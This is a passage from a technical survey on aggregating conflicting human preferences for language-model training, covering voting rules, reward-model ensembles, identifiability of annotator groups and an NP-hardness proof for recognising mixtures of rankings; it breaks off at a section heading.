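About 17% of the PrefLib tournaments described earlier had a cycle, but their subjects and numbers of candidates vary too widely for this to be an estimate of how often cycles occur in people's preferences between language model responses. Many preference datasets for language models, such as MultiPref, compare too few pairs of responses per prompt to form a cycle.

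Studies that use models as judges can compare every pair of responses, and Pásztor and colleagues did so with 20 responses per prompt. They used HelpSteer2, in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained one reward model for each quality and treated the five models as annotators. The majority preferences contained a cycle for 57% of the prompts. About a third of the prompts had between one and nine cycles, and 2.5% had at least a thousand.

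Each of the five models ranks the responses consistently, so these are true Condorcet cycles. But the voters are qualities of a text rather than people, and on held-out data the models agreed with the human ratings only 59% to 78% of the time. Cycles were also much rarer than random rankings would produce. Five random rankings of 20 responses would give about 79 cyclic triples on average, whereas 43% of the prompts had none. Pásztor and colleagues also cite reports of cycles in the judgements of single language models, but those arise because the judge itself lacks a consistent ranking.

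### Arguments for and against each rule

Borda's rule favours responses that many people find acceptable. In the 60/40 population, B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% rank A last. The usual objection is that the rule rewards bland compromises over distinctive answers that some people love and others dislike. Halpern and colleagues mention both sides of this argument.

A more technical objection concerns clones, which are responses so similar that annotators rank them next to each other. B and C are clones, since both groups of annotators rank them side by side. Without C, Borda's rule would choose A by 60% to 40%. Adding C, a slightly worse version of B, makes B the winner, because B then gets credit for beating C.

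Adding an exact copy of a response can also change the Borda scores, even though nobody's preferences have changed. In Condorcet's cycle with shares of 2/3, all three responses have a Borda score of 1/2. If the list contains B twice, A's score rises to 5/9 because A now beats two responses, and C's falls to 4/9 because it loses to two. A language model can easily produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the reward can depend on how many of them end up in the data.

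Ariel Procaccia and co-authors proposed giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours. In the example, each copy of B would count half, which restores the three-way tie. They proved that with this weighting, adding a near-copy changes the rewards very little, provided that large rewards carry a small penalty and similar responses have similar shares. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide how to measure similarity.

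Copeland's rule puts a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. Majority labels also make sense if annotators are trying to judge the same fact and sometimes make mistakes, because voting cancels some of the errors. If they really disagree, the labels discard the size of the minority, so a split of 51% to 49% counts as much as unanimity. Copeland's rule doesn't avoid the problem with copies either. In the cycle with two copies of B, A beats both copies and comes first.

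Maximal lotteries treat exact copies of a response correctly, since the copies share the probability that a single version would have had. Near-copies can still change the result, however similar they are. If 50.1% of annotators prefer a lightly edited version of a Condorcet winner to the original, and both versions get the same vote shares against every other response, the edited version gets all the probability. When there are only two responses, a 50.1% majority also gives its preferred response all the probability, so maximal lotteries protect minorities only when the majorities form a cycle.

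Pásztor and colleagues object that random choice may be unsuitable where users need consistent answers. They propose training a model in two roles. The first gives a response, and the second sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. In Condorcet's cycle, a user who draws up to three responses from a maximal lottery has a 70% chance of seeing their favourite at least once. In the two-role method, each new response beats the last, so three responses always cover the whole cycle.

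### What the shares leave out

All these rules use only the shares, which do not show how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60% in the example value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the 40% value B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. The average value is 0.94 for B and 0.6 for A. Now suppose the 60% value B at only 0.1, and the 40% value A at 0.9 and C at 0.95. The rankings and shares are the same, but the averages are now 0.46 for B and 0.96 for A, so no rule that uses only the shares can choose the better response in both cases.

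Social choice theorists measure this loss by distortion, the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value of the chosen policy, in the worst case that fits the shares. Halpern and colleagues report results by Paul Gölz and co-authors for annotators who value responses between 0 and 1 and choose according to a Bradley–Terry model. A number η describes how reliably annotators choose the response they value more. For large η, the worst-case distortion of reward training without the KL penalty is between about η and a constant times η². With one comparison per annotator, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about η/2, and maximal lotteries achieve this. This is a strong argument for Nash learning, but a worst-case guarantee does not mean that it gives the better response in a typical case.

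The shares do not record which answers came from the same person, so asking each annotator for more than one comparison provides additional information. If annotators split evenly between two responses, the cause may be general indifference or two groups with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons per annotator are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the distribution of annotator types.

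### Which standards carry over from elections?

Dai and Fleisig divide preference training into the problems of combining conflicting preferences and predicting preferences about new responses. They argue that research has focused almost exclusively on prediction. Because a reward function must score responses that no annotator has seen, they revise some of the standards for voting rules and set others aside. For example, they consider resistance to strategic voting less important when there are very many alternatives and the outcome is a set of scores. They also discuss a concurrent position paper by Vincent Conitzer and co-authors, which emphasizes standards related to voter behavior more than they do.

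Dai and Fleisig keep the standard of Condorcet consistency, which requires that a Condorcet winner win. Their version compares the average values that annotators give to two responses, rather than which response the majority prefers. In the first case above, it would require a higher score for B, although 60% of annotators prefer A.

Another standard is unanimity: a response everyone prefers to another should get the higher reward. Borda's rule meets this standard whenever each annotator has a consistent ranking. If p(a,b) = 1, the triangle inequality gives p(b,c) ≤ p(b,a) + p(a,c) = p(a,c) for every other response c, so a has the higher total. This guarantee can fail for real reward models, whose parameters affect all responses. Luise Ge and co-authors proved in 2024 that a reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference, even with complete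 data. The weights that best fit the other comparisons can put the unanimous pair in the wrong order.

### No need for a mixture

Borda's rule, Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries work on any weighted tournament, whether or not it is realizable. For a cycle of three responses, Borda's and Copeland's rules give a three-way tie and the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of 1/3, whether the three shares are all 2/3, which is realizable, or all 1, which is not.

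Each of these three methods combines the shares into a single policy, and its calculation takes polynomial time for a fixed list of responses, so the NP-hardness of the membership problem is no obstacle. Whether a mixture of rankings could produce the shares matters only when a method tries to reproduce them with several rankings, as the reward ensembles proposed in 2025 do.

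## 2025: representing a population by several reward functions

In June 2025, Halpern and colleagues proposed training several reward functions for one population and giving each a weight, so that together they disagree as often as the annotators do. They call this weighted set an ensemble. Developers would then train a separate policy on each reward function.

Other methods with several reward functions usually sort annotators into groups first, by demographics or by the similarity of their answers. Halpern and colleagues object that preferences change with context, that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that small groups may supply too little data. Their method uses only the preference shares, so it doesn't require a record of who gave which answer.

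### Pairwise calibration

Suppose an ensemble has reward functions r₁, …, rₖ with weights α₁, …, αₖ that are at least zero and sum to one. Each reward function casts a whole vote for the response it scores higher, however small the gap. The ensemble's share for a over b is

q(a,b) = the sum of αⱼ over all reward functions with rⱼ(a) > rⱼ(b).

The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of

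(q(a,b) − p(a,b))²

is at most ε, where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses drawn from the original model. It is perfectly calibrated if the average is zero.

Two reward functions with the rankings ABC and BCA and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are perfectly calibrated for the 60/40 population of the previous section. The best single reward function ranks the options ABC. It predicts a share of 1 for A over B and for A over C, where the true shares are 0.6, so its average squared error is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0)/3, or about 0.107, if the three pairs are equally common. Standard reward training produces the ranking BAC here, which has an error of about 0.173.

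Each reward function counts entirely towards the response it scores higher, but a policy trained on it can still give the other response. Suppose a and b were equally likely in the original model, reward functions with 90% of the ensemble's weight score a higher, and the reward gap is always 1. With β = 1, each policy gives the response its reward function scores higher 73% of the time when it gives one of the two. A policy drawn by weight therefore gives a only about 68% of the time, not 90%. Halpern and colleagues considered a definition based on the policies' probabilities, but chose to compare rewards because this makes the theory and the training more tractable. The two definitions agree in the limit of large β.

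### Ensembles and mixtures of rankings

For one prompt and m responses, a perfectly calibrated ensemble is the same as a mixture of linear orders that induces the given weighted tournament.

Each reward function in an ensemble ranks the responses in a linear order, provided there are no ties. Giving each order the total weight of the reward functions that produce it yields a mixture, that is, a probability distribution over rankings. This mixture induces the shares q(a,b), because rⱼ(a) > rⱼ(b) exactly when the ranking from rⱼ places a above b.

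We can turn a mixture into an ensemble by replacing each ranking that has positive weight with a reward function of the same weight. The reward function scores the ranking's top response m, the next m − 1, and so on down to 1. The ensemble again has the same shares as the mixture. This assumes that the available reward functions can order the responses in every way the mixture requires.

An average of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so if every pair can occur in the average, perfect calibration means q(a,b) = p(a,b) for all pairs. A perfectly calibrated ensemble therefore exists exactly when the tournament is realizable. Finding one is thus NP-hard, even when the annotators' own rankings guarantee that it exists.

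With several prompts, the same set of weights must reproduce the preferences for every prompt. This is no obstacle if a reward function can combine any ranking for one prompt with any ranking for another. For example, if one prompt requires two rankings with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and another requires two with weights 0.5 and 0.5, three reward functions with weights 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 can reproduce the preferences for both.

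### How many reward functions are necessary

A population of 100,000 annotators may hold tens of thousands of different rankings of ten responses. By Carathéodory's theorem, mentioned in the first section, an ensemble needs at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 reward functions to reproduce the population's pairwise preference shares over m responses exactly. For ten responses, that is at most 46 reward functions.

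The proof removes rankings one at a time. Let N = m(m−1)/2 be the number of pairs, and suppose a mixture uses k rankings, with k greater than N + 1. We look for numbers c₁, …, cₖ, not all zero, such that subtracting any multiple of them from the weights changes neither the total weight nor any share. These conditions give N + 1 linear equations in k unknowns. There are more unknowns than equations, so a nonzero solution exists. We then subtract t·cᵢ from each weight, increasing t from zero until a weight first reaches zero. This must happen because the cᵢ sum to zero and are not all zero, so at least one is positive. Dropping a ranking whose weight is now zero leaves all the shares unchanged. We can repeat this until at most N + 1 rankings remain.

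With three responses, N + 1 is 4. If all six rankings have weight 1/6, every share is 1/2. ABC and CBA are opposites, and so are BAC and CAB, so moving equal weight from ABC to BAC and from CBA to CAB changes no share. Moving all the weight on ABC and CBA this way leaves four rankings, with weight 1/3 each on BAC and CAB and 1/6 each on ACB and BCA.

For ten responses, which make 45 pairs, the limit is 46 rankings, and almost every realizable tournament requires that many. Mixtures of 45 given rankings have only 44 free weights, so they fill a region of at most 44 dimensions in a 45-dimensional space. There are only finitely many ways to choose the 45 rankings, so all these regions together have zero volume.

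For several prompts, N is the total number of response pairs across all of them. A thousand prompts with ten responses each give 45,000 pairs and can require 45,001 reward functions. Exact calibration is therefore impractical for a realistic set of prompts, even if the ensemble were easy to find, and Halpern and colleagues aim for small ensembles and accept some error.

### What the shares cannot reveal

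Suppose half of the annotators rank the responses ABC and half rank them CBA. Every pairwise preference share is then 1/2, as it would be if half ranked them BAC and half CAB. B is nobody's first choice in the first population, but in the second it is the first choice of half the annotators and the last choice of the other half.

The difference matters once developers train a policy on each reward function, because with enough training each policy mostly gives the response its reward function ranks first. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use the policies. A system can draw one at random according to the weights, choose the one that best matches a user's stated preference, or collect answers from all of them and show these side by side or merge them into a consensus statement.

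Suppose half the annotators rank the answers ABC and half rank them CBA, but the algorithm finds the ensemble with BAC and CAB. This ensemble is perfectly calibrated. If the system draws policies at random, it gives B half of the time, although nobody ranks B first, and almost never gives A, the favourite of half the annotators. No policy suits a user who wants A, and a list of the policies' answers omits A too. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the ensemble already matches the annotators' shares exactly.

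Such ambiguity is normal because there are usually more weights than equations to determine them. For three responses, the six weights must satisfy four equations, one for each share and one for the total. For ten responses, there are more than three million weights and only 46 equations. The 60/40 population is an exception because its shares determine it completely. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim for any calibrated ensemble rather than the true one. They acknowledge that an ensemble calibrated on pairs may still give the wrong proportions of first choices among three or more responses.

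The shares also don't show how annotators' opinions on different prompts are correlated. Suppose half of the annotators prefer a formal answer to one prompt, and half prefer a short answer to another. An ensemble is equally well calibrated whether the reward functions that prefer the formal answer also prefer the short one or the long one. Each reward function in a calibrated ensemble ranks the answers to each prompt consistently, but its combination of rankings across prompts may not match that of any real annotator.

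### Asking each annotator for more

With three responses, two comparisons per annotator are enough to find the weight of every ranking in the population. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C has the ranking ABC, so the fraction of annotators who give both answers is the weight of ABC. The same method gives the weights of the other five rankings, and different annotators can answer different pairs of questions. For example, people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C in the population with ABC and CBA, but they prefer C to B in the population with BAC and CAB.

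Alternatively, we can ask annotators for the best of the three and combine the answers with the shares. Someone who prefers B to C either ranks B first or has the ranking ABC, so

w(ABC) = p(B,C) − the fraction who rank B first.

This is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 when the annotators hold ABC and CBA, and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 when they hold BAC and CAB.

Neither method is enough for four responses. Two comparisons per annotator give at most 22 independent equations for the 24 weights: one for the total, six for the shares, and 15 for the ways to combine two different questions. An example in *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of questions can fail too. One population is half ABCD and half BADC, and the other is half ABDC and half BACD. For any three of the four responses, both populations contain the same rankings in the same proportions, so even complete rankings of three cannot distinguish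 them. Asking for the best of all four doesn't help either, because A and B each get half of the first choices in both populations. Asking the same person to compare A with B and C with D does distinguish them. People who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, but prefer D to C in the second.

Results for longer lists therefore need assumptions about how preferences arise. In the models from the previous section, which recover annotator types from two comparisons per annotator, each annotator scores responses by a weighted sum of known features. Chidambaram and co-authors assume that annotators answer with Bradley–Terry noise, while Ge and co-authors assume no noise. In the same 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Cherapanamjeri and co-authors, who assume hidden utilities and show that, under structural conditions, best-of-three questions identify the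 population almost completely. Halpern and colleagues also mention response times, which can carry information about how strongly an annotator prefers one response.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, have the more modest goal of finding one policy that maximises the average reward across several types of user. They prove that even the order of the responses by average reward cannot be determined from anonymous single comparisons. Two answers from the same person supply part of the missing information. Suppose an annotator is asked the same question twice, with independent noise, and let J be the probability that they choose a both times. Then J − p(a,b)² measures how much the types differ. If everyone is indifferent, J is 1/4 and J − p(a,b)² is 0. If half of the annotators always choose a and half always choose b, J is 1/2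 and J − p(a,b)² is 1/4. In practice, J is estimated by a model trained on pairs of answers from the same annotator to different questions. Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to correct direct preference optimization, which brings it closer to the best policy but does not fully reach it.

If every type answers every pair, one can find the best policy exactly by keeping only the unanimous answers. Suppose three types choose a over b with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. All three choose a in 8.1% of cases and b in 0.9%, a ratio of 9 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of this ratio is the sum of the three types' reward gaps between a and b, or three times the average gap. But the method discards the other 91% of cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this waste is unavoidable for any method that trains the policy directly with a loss of this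 kind and converges to the best policy.

They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B for three simulated types of user, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium-length. With unanimous labels, agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for the trained policy and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a separate reward model.

### Recovering groups from full rankings

If annotators rank every response on a fixed list, counting their rankings gives the population's mixture directly. But when each person's ranking is noisy, counting alone does not identify the groups behind the rankings. Li and colleagues model the population as k groups, each following the Luce model from the previous section, also called the Plackett–Luce model. Each group has its own reward function r and gives a response a the weight e^(r(a)), so the result is again an ensemble. Training alternates between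 estimating which group each ranking probably came from and updating each group's reward function on the rankings it probably produced.

Li and colleagues adapt a 2016 result by Zhao and co-authors, which implies that k groups are not identifiable from rankings of m responses when m is at most 2k − 1. Three groups therefore require rankings of at least six responses. With pairs, if 70% of annotators prefer A to B, there could be two equal groups in which 90% and 50% prefer A, or two in which 80% and 60% do. In a synthetic test with three or four known groups, a model trained on pairs did no better than random guessing at assigning rankings to groups, but it recovered the groups when trained on longer rankings.

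Long rankings are expensive to collect, so the method adds responses from the base model and places them below the annotators' ranked responses, in no particular order. Li and colleagues prove that this makes the groups identifiable if annotators rank at least two responses, the method adds at least k more, and no two added responses have the same score in any group.

The theorem concerns the probabilities of all rankings of this form, including those with added responses at the top. But annotators never judge the added responses, and the method always ranks them last, so the theorem does not fully justify the procedure. Li and colleagues checked this choice with trained scoring models, which placed just over 81% of the added responses below the existing ones. The case for using the procedure depends on experiments. On the datasets UltraFeedback and PERSONA, the paper reports average improvements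 of 43.7% in assigning rankings to groups and 15.2% in predicting rankings, compared with a single Plackett–Luce model or a mixture of Bradley–Terry models.

### One policy in proportion to first choices

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, keep to anonymous pairwise comparisons and a single policy. Their aim is to give each response a probability close to the fraction of annotators who rank it first. The shares don't determine this fraction, but they limit it. Everyone who ranks a first prefers a to every other response, so the fraction is at most

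u(a) = the smallest share p(a,b) over all other responses b.

The policy gives each response a probability proportional to u(a). Finding the exact range of possible group sizes would require knowing which tournaments are realizable, but these upper bounds require only the smallest share for each response.

The table compares the policy with the maximal lottery on six populations. These are the 60/40 population, the 45/45/10 population from the previous section, the two populations in which every share is 1/2, and two more from Kim and colleagues in which p(A,B), p(A,C) and p(B,C) are all 2/3. Probabilities are in percent, in the order A, B, C.

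| Population | First choices | Proportional policy | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% ABC, 40% BCA | 60, 40, 0 | 60, 40, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| 45% ABC, 45% BCA, 10% CAB | 45, 45, 10 | 45, 45, 10 | 80, 10, 10 |
| 1/2 ABC, 1/2 CBA | 50, 0, 50 | 33, 33, 33 | any |
| 1/2 BAC, 1/2 CAB | 0, 50, 50 | 33, 33, 33 | any |
| 2/3 ABC, 1/3 CBA | 67, 0, 33 | 50, 25, 25 | 100, 0, 0 |
| 1/3 each of ABC, BAC, CAB | 33, 33, 33 | 50, 25, 25 | 100, 0, 0 |

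When the upper bounds sum to 1, as in the 60/40 and 45/45/10 populations, the policy matches the first choices exactly. Otherwise it compromises between populations that have the same shares.

Kim and colleagues prove that the policy satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if a response moves up in someone's ranking, its probability does not fall.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers a to b, then a is at least as likely as b.
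- Population-proportional alignment: each response's probability is at least a fraction α of the group that ranks it first. The fraction can depend on the population but must be positive.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its preferences cannot raise its favourite's probability above a limit that grows linearly with the size of the group and reaches 1 only if the group is the whole population.

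Borda's rule and maximal lotteries both violate the two population axioms. Choosing an annotator at random and giving their favourite response satisfies all four axioms, but nobody can compute the resulting probabilities from the pairwise shares.

For the proportional policy, α is at least 1 divided by the sum of the upper bounds. No method that uses only the shares can guarantee an α above 2/m for every population. This is because when all shares are 1/2, any policy gives some response a probability of at most 1/m, and that response may be the first choice of half the annotators. With three responses, the limit is 2/3, which the proportional policy reaches in the table.

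A group that makes up a fraction w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2. This is a weak limit for small groups, since it allows a group of 10% to reach 55%. The paper also gives a tighter bound, u/(u + 1 − w), where u is the upper bound for the group's favourite. For the 10% of annotators with the ranking CAB in the table, this bound equals 10%, so they cannot gain by misreporting.

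Always choosing a Condorcet winner conflicts with proportionality because it leaves nothing for the minority. Kim and colleagues therefore add an adjustable parameter that shifts probability towards the response with the largest u. When the parameter is at its extreme, the policy always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one.

The test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and scored each policy by how often people preferred its film to one drawn at random. Reward training and Nash learning scored about 78% and 77%, but their α was 0 because at least one film that was someone's favourite had no chance of appearing. The proportional policy scored 60%, with an α of 0.49. The upper bounds on group size averaged 19% of the population, while the average group was only 5%, so the guaranteed α was about 0.26.

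The tests on language models used only simulated groups. In one, 1,000 simulated people with random tastes ranked ten colours. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the proportional method beat the original model 62% of the time and had an α of 0.09. With direct preference optimization, the win rate was 86% and α was 0. In the other test, GPT-4.1 wrote responses for two groups that made up 80% and 20% of the population, then classified the trained model's answers by group. The proportional method had an α of 0.50, compared with 0.38 for direct preference optimization, when the groups differed in whether they wanted a friendly style, and 0.14 compared with 0.13 when they differed in expertise. Kim and colleagues describe the results as initial evidence that the method works at scale.

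### When to mirror a population

Even an ensemble that matched the population exactly would not suit every question. In the 2025 paper, Halpern and colleagues write that on highly contested or sensitive issues they do not want a model to mirror the population or to express an opinion of its own. A neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, but they add that frequent refusals make a system less useful and that an apparently neutral answer can be biased in how it frames the issue.

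Another reason they prefer small ensembles is that a separate reward function for every person could reinforce existing biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation, while a few reward functions still preserve some of the disagreement.

Shirali and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should use a trained policy to find out or represent what a population wants, even if the method estimates the average reward correctly. They regard the policy as a tool for making decisions, and they consider how to combine people's preferences a social and political question. For example, a policymaker might deliberately give disadvantaged people more weight than their share of the population.

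## 2025: the proof that recognising a mixture of rankings is NP-hard

An appendix to the 2025 paper by Halpern and colleagues proves that the membership problem is NP-hard. The proof assumes that a fast algorithm exists for deciding whether a weighted tournament is realizable, and uses it to solve the feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard. The algorithm returns only a yes or no for one tournament at a time, so most of the proof explains how to use these results to find the best ranking of a graph's nodes.

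### Backward arrows as a linear function

Take a directed graph whose nodes are the m responses. An arrow from a to b points backwards in a ranking that places b above a. For a mixture of rankings, the average number of backward arrows is

N(p) = the sum of p(b,a) over all arrows from a to b.

N is a linear function of the shares, so it is defined at every point of the linear ordering polytope, and its value for a mixture is the weighted average of its values for the rankings in the mixture. That average cannot be lower than the value for the best of those rankings, so the minimum of N over the polytope is the size of the smallest feedback arc set.

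For the loop from A to B to C and back to A, N(p) = p(B,A) + p(C,B) + p(A,C). Its minimum on the polytope is 1, which the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB and all their mixtures reach. If the three shares could be any numbers between 0 and 1, N could fall to 0, at the tournament where each arrow has a share of 1. Minimising a linear function over that whole range is trivial. The difficulty comes from the regions that the polytope excludes, and only the membership test gives information about them.

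### From membership to optimisation

The central step is a theorem from a 1988 book by Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver. It concerns a convex set K in d dimensions, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose we know a point x₀ and two radii r and R such that K contains the ball of radius r around x₀ and lies inside the ball of radius R around it. Suppose we also have a test that decides whether any given point belongs to K. Then for every linear function and every ε > 0, we can find a point z within distance ε of K at which the function is at most

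min + ε · (max − min),

where min and max are its lowest and highest values on K. If each use of the test counts as one step, the number of steps is polynomial in d, log(R/r), log(1/ε) and the length of the function's coefficients. The coordinates of the points to be tested also stay short.

Halpern and colleagues quote the theorem without the condition that z lies close to K. The proof needs this condition because a point far outside K could have a value well below the true minimum. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (Lee, Sidford and Vempala, 2017) includes the condition in its version, and its method shows how the theorem works.

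When the test rejects a point y, we want a plane with y on one side and all of K on the other. We first use the test in a binary search to find how far we can move from x₀ towards y before leaving K. We then shift the starting point slightly along one coordinate and measure the distance again in the same direction. After doing this for each coordinate, we know how the surface of K slopes near the exit, which gives the plane.

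With three responses, let x₀ be the tournament with all shares equal to 1/2, and let y be the impossible tournament with p(A,B) = p(B,C) = p(C,A) = 1. If all three shares rise together from 1/2, the line leaves the polytope when each has risen by 1/6, at 2/3. If one share starts at 1/2 + t instead, the line leaves after a rise of 1/6 − t/3, whichever share it is. All three shares therefore affect the exit equally, so the plane has the equation

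p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) = 2.

This is the boundary of a triangle inequality, which we recovered using only yes-or-no answers. On a more complicated surface, the shifted lines can leave through different faces and give a misleading slope. Lee and colleagues avoid this by choosing the shifts at random within a very small region, because the surface is close to flat in almost every such region.

With separating planes available, the ellipsoid method can minimise the function. It keeps an ellipsoid, or stretched ball, that contains all the points still under consideration, and begins with the ball of radius R. At each step we test the centre. If the centre is outside K, a separating plane eliminates half of the ellipsoid. If it is inside, we discard the half in which the function is higher. A new ellipsoid encloses the half that remains, with a volume at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times that of the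 old one. Apart from rounding errors, the method needs at most

2d(d+1) · log(R/(rε))

steps to find a point whose value is close enough to the minimum.

Lee and colleagues estimate that the original reduction in the 1988 book calls the membership test at least d¹⁰ times, while theirs calls it about d² times, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so d¹⁰ is about 34 quadrillion and d² is about two thousand. The hardness proof works with either number, because both are polynomial in d.

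Conversely, a fast algorithm for finding the best ranking would give a fast way to decide membership. A tournament is unrealizable exactly when some list of weights on the pairs gives it a higher score than every ranking. The ellipsoid method could search for such a list, using the ranking algorithm to check each candidate. Deciding membership and finding the best ranking are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

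### The ball around the even split

To apply the theorem to the linear ordering polytope, we need x₀, r and R. The dimension is d = m(m−1)/2, the number of pairs. Halpern and colleagues take x₀ to be the even split, where every share is 1/2. Every share in a ranking is 0 or 1, so a ranking differs from x₀ by 1/2 in each coordinate and lies at distance √d/2 from it. The rankings are the corners of the polytope, so the whole polytope lies in the ball of radius R = √d/2 around x₀.

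The inner ball comes from McGarvey's construction. Two annotators who form a McGarvey pair produce a share of 1 for one response over another and 1/2 for every other pair. The polytope therefore contains the points that lie 1/2 away from x₀ along each axis, in both directions. By mixing these 2d points, we can produce any tournament whose shares differ from 1/2 by amounts that add up to at most 1/2. For a point at distance s from x₀, the differences add up to at most s√d, so the polytope contains the ball of radius

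r = 1/(2√d).

For three responses, r is about 0.289, and the ball just touches the two faces where the triangle inequalities cut the cube. Halpern and colleagues give a radius of 1/√d, which is twice as large. That cannot be right for three responses, because the radius would be 0.577 and x₀ is only 0.5 from the faces of the cube. The error is harmless because the running time depends only on the logarithm of R/r, which is d with the correct radius and d/2 with the stated one.

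### Rounding to a whole number

The smallest feedback arc set has a whole number of arrows. If we choose ε below 1/(2d), N(z) exceeds the minimum by less than 1/2. It can also fall below the minimum, because z may lie slightly outside the polytope. The coefficients of N are all −1, 0 or 1, so moving a distance of ε changes N by at most ε√d, which is also less than 1/2. Rounding N(z) to the nearest whole number therefore gives the exact size of the smallest feedback arc set.

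For ten responses and ε = 1/(2d), the formula for the ellipsoid method gives at most about 34,000 steps, each with many calls to the membership test. This is very slow for a problem that a computer can solve by trying all rankings. But the number of steps grows only polynomially with m, while the number of rankings grows as m!. A polynomial-time membership test would therefore solve the feedback arc set problem in polynomial time, which would prove P = NP.

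### Finding a mixture and checking one

The theorem in the main text of the 2025 paper is about finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble, while the appendix shows that deciding whether one exists is hard. Finding one is therefore hard too, because the time-limit argument from the first section turns any fast algorithm for finding an ensemble into a fast way to decide whether one exists.

As the first section explained, the problem is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete under Cook's definition, because a mixture with at most d + 1 rankings is a certificate for "yes". The length of its weights has an explicit bound. We can choose the rankings so that the weights are the only solution of a system of n ≤ d + 1 equations in n unknowns, with coefficients of 0 and 1. If q is a common denominator of the shares, Cramer's rule makes each weight a whole number divided by q·D, where D is the system's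 determinant, taken without its sign. By a bound due to Jacques Hadamard, D is at most

(n+1)^((n+1)/2) / 2ⁿ.

For ten responses, n is at most 46 and D has at most 26 digits. The number of digits in D grows only slightly faster than n, so the certificate stays short.

### Earlier remarks and a second proof

Economists and psychologists had noted the hardness before 2025. In *Testing Probabilistic Models of Choice using Column Generation* (2018), Smeulders, Davis-Stober and colleagues call the problem NP-complete and give a short argument. They credit Megiddo with showing in 1977 that testing choice probabilities amounts to testing membership in the linear ordering polytope, and they cite Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver for the equivalence of optimisation and separation. But a separation algorithm must supply a violated inequality whenever the answer is "no", and a membership test doesn't.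 The inner ball closes this gap, but Smeulders, Davis-Stober and colleagues don't mention it in their argument.

In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) state without proof that Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye's test of random utility is NP-hard. Computing time was one of their objections to measuring how rational a person's choices are by the distance from the nearest random utility model.

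Other papers used the hardness of finding the best ranking to explain why nobody had a complete list of conditions. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* cites this hardness as the reason to doubt that a tractable list exists for every number of alternatives. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) says that a manageable characterisation seems out of reach for a similar reason.

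Chang and colleagues published another complete proof in November 2026. They cite the remarks from 2018 and 2023 and write that, to their knowledge, nobody had provided a detailed proof, although the 2025 appendix already contained one for data that cover all pairs. Both proofs follow the same route from membership to optimisation, but the later one goes further in some respects.

The general problem covers choices from larger sets as well as from pairs. It includes the all-pairs version as a special case, so it is at least as hard. Chang and colleagues also deduce that finding the realizable point nearest to given choice frequencies is NP-hard, since the distance is zero exactly when the frequencies are realizable. Statistical tests of random utility models often rely on this distance.

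The 2025 proof also starts from the linear ordering problem with arbitrary rational weights. Rounding to a whole number is not enough for such weights, so the proof uses another theorem from the 1988 book, which turns a nearly optimal point into an exactly optimal one if the polytope's corners and facets have short descriptions. Each corner here is a list of zeros and ones, and the proof shows that each facet inequality needs at most 6m⁶ binary digits.

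For the inner ball, the proof uses d + 1 rankings that lead from one ranking to its reverse. With four responses, these are 1234, 2134, 2314, 2341, 3241, 3421 and 4321. Each step swaps two neighbours and changes a different share, so the seven points span all six dimensions. A general theorem then guarantees a ball of radius 2^(−42m¹²) around their average. For ten responses, the exponent is −42 trillion, and writing the radius in binary would take about five terabytes. The proof still works because that length is polynomial in m. The ball can be much larger. The largest one around the average that fits inside the simplex formed by these points has radius 1/(√2·(d+1)), or about 0.015 for ten responses.

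### Worst cases and restricted rankings

The proof concerns the worst case as m grows and doesn't identify any particular tournament as hard. The hard cases are somewhere among the points that the ellipsoid method would test.

Random shares are usually easy to reject. In *A Non-Parametric Test of Stochastic Preferences*, Smeulders, Regenwetter and Spieksma drew the shares for 20 items at random. All ten of their examples were unrealizable, and a program took about six seconds on average to show this. The triangle inequalities alone explain the result. Three random shares satisfy the inequalities for their triple with probability 2/3. Among 20 items, we can choose 60 triples such that no two have a pair in common, so each triple passes or fails independently of the others. The probability that all 60 pass is (2/3)⁶⁰, or about 3 in 100 billion.

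The theorem also assumes that annotators may hold any ranking. Suppose instead that they differ only in how long they want a response to be, and that each likes responses less the further they are from a preferred length in either direction. Social choice theorists call such rankings single-peaked. Anyone who prefers a short response to a medium one must then also prefer the short one to a long one, so

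p(short, medium) ≤ p(short, long),

and the same holds with short and long exchanged. Smeulders and co-authors proved that a tournament comes from single-peaked rankings exactly when the responses can be arranged in a line such that all triples satisfy these two conditions. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether such an arrangement exists, even if nobody knows in advance which property the line represents. Condorcet's cycle with shares of 2/3 fails for every arrangement, although it is realizable with unrestricted rankings.

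### How exact the answer has to be

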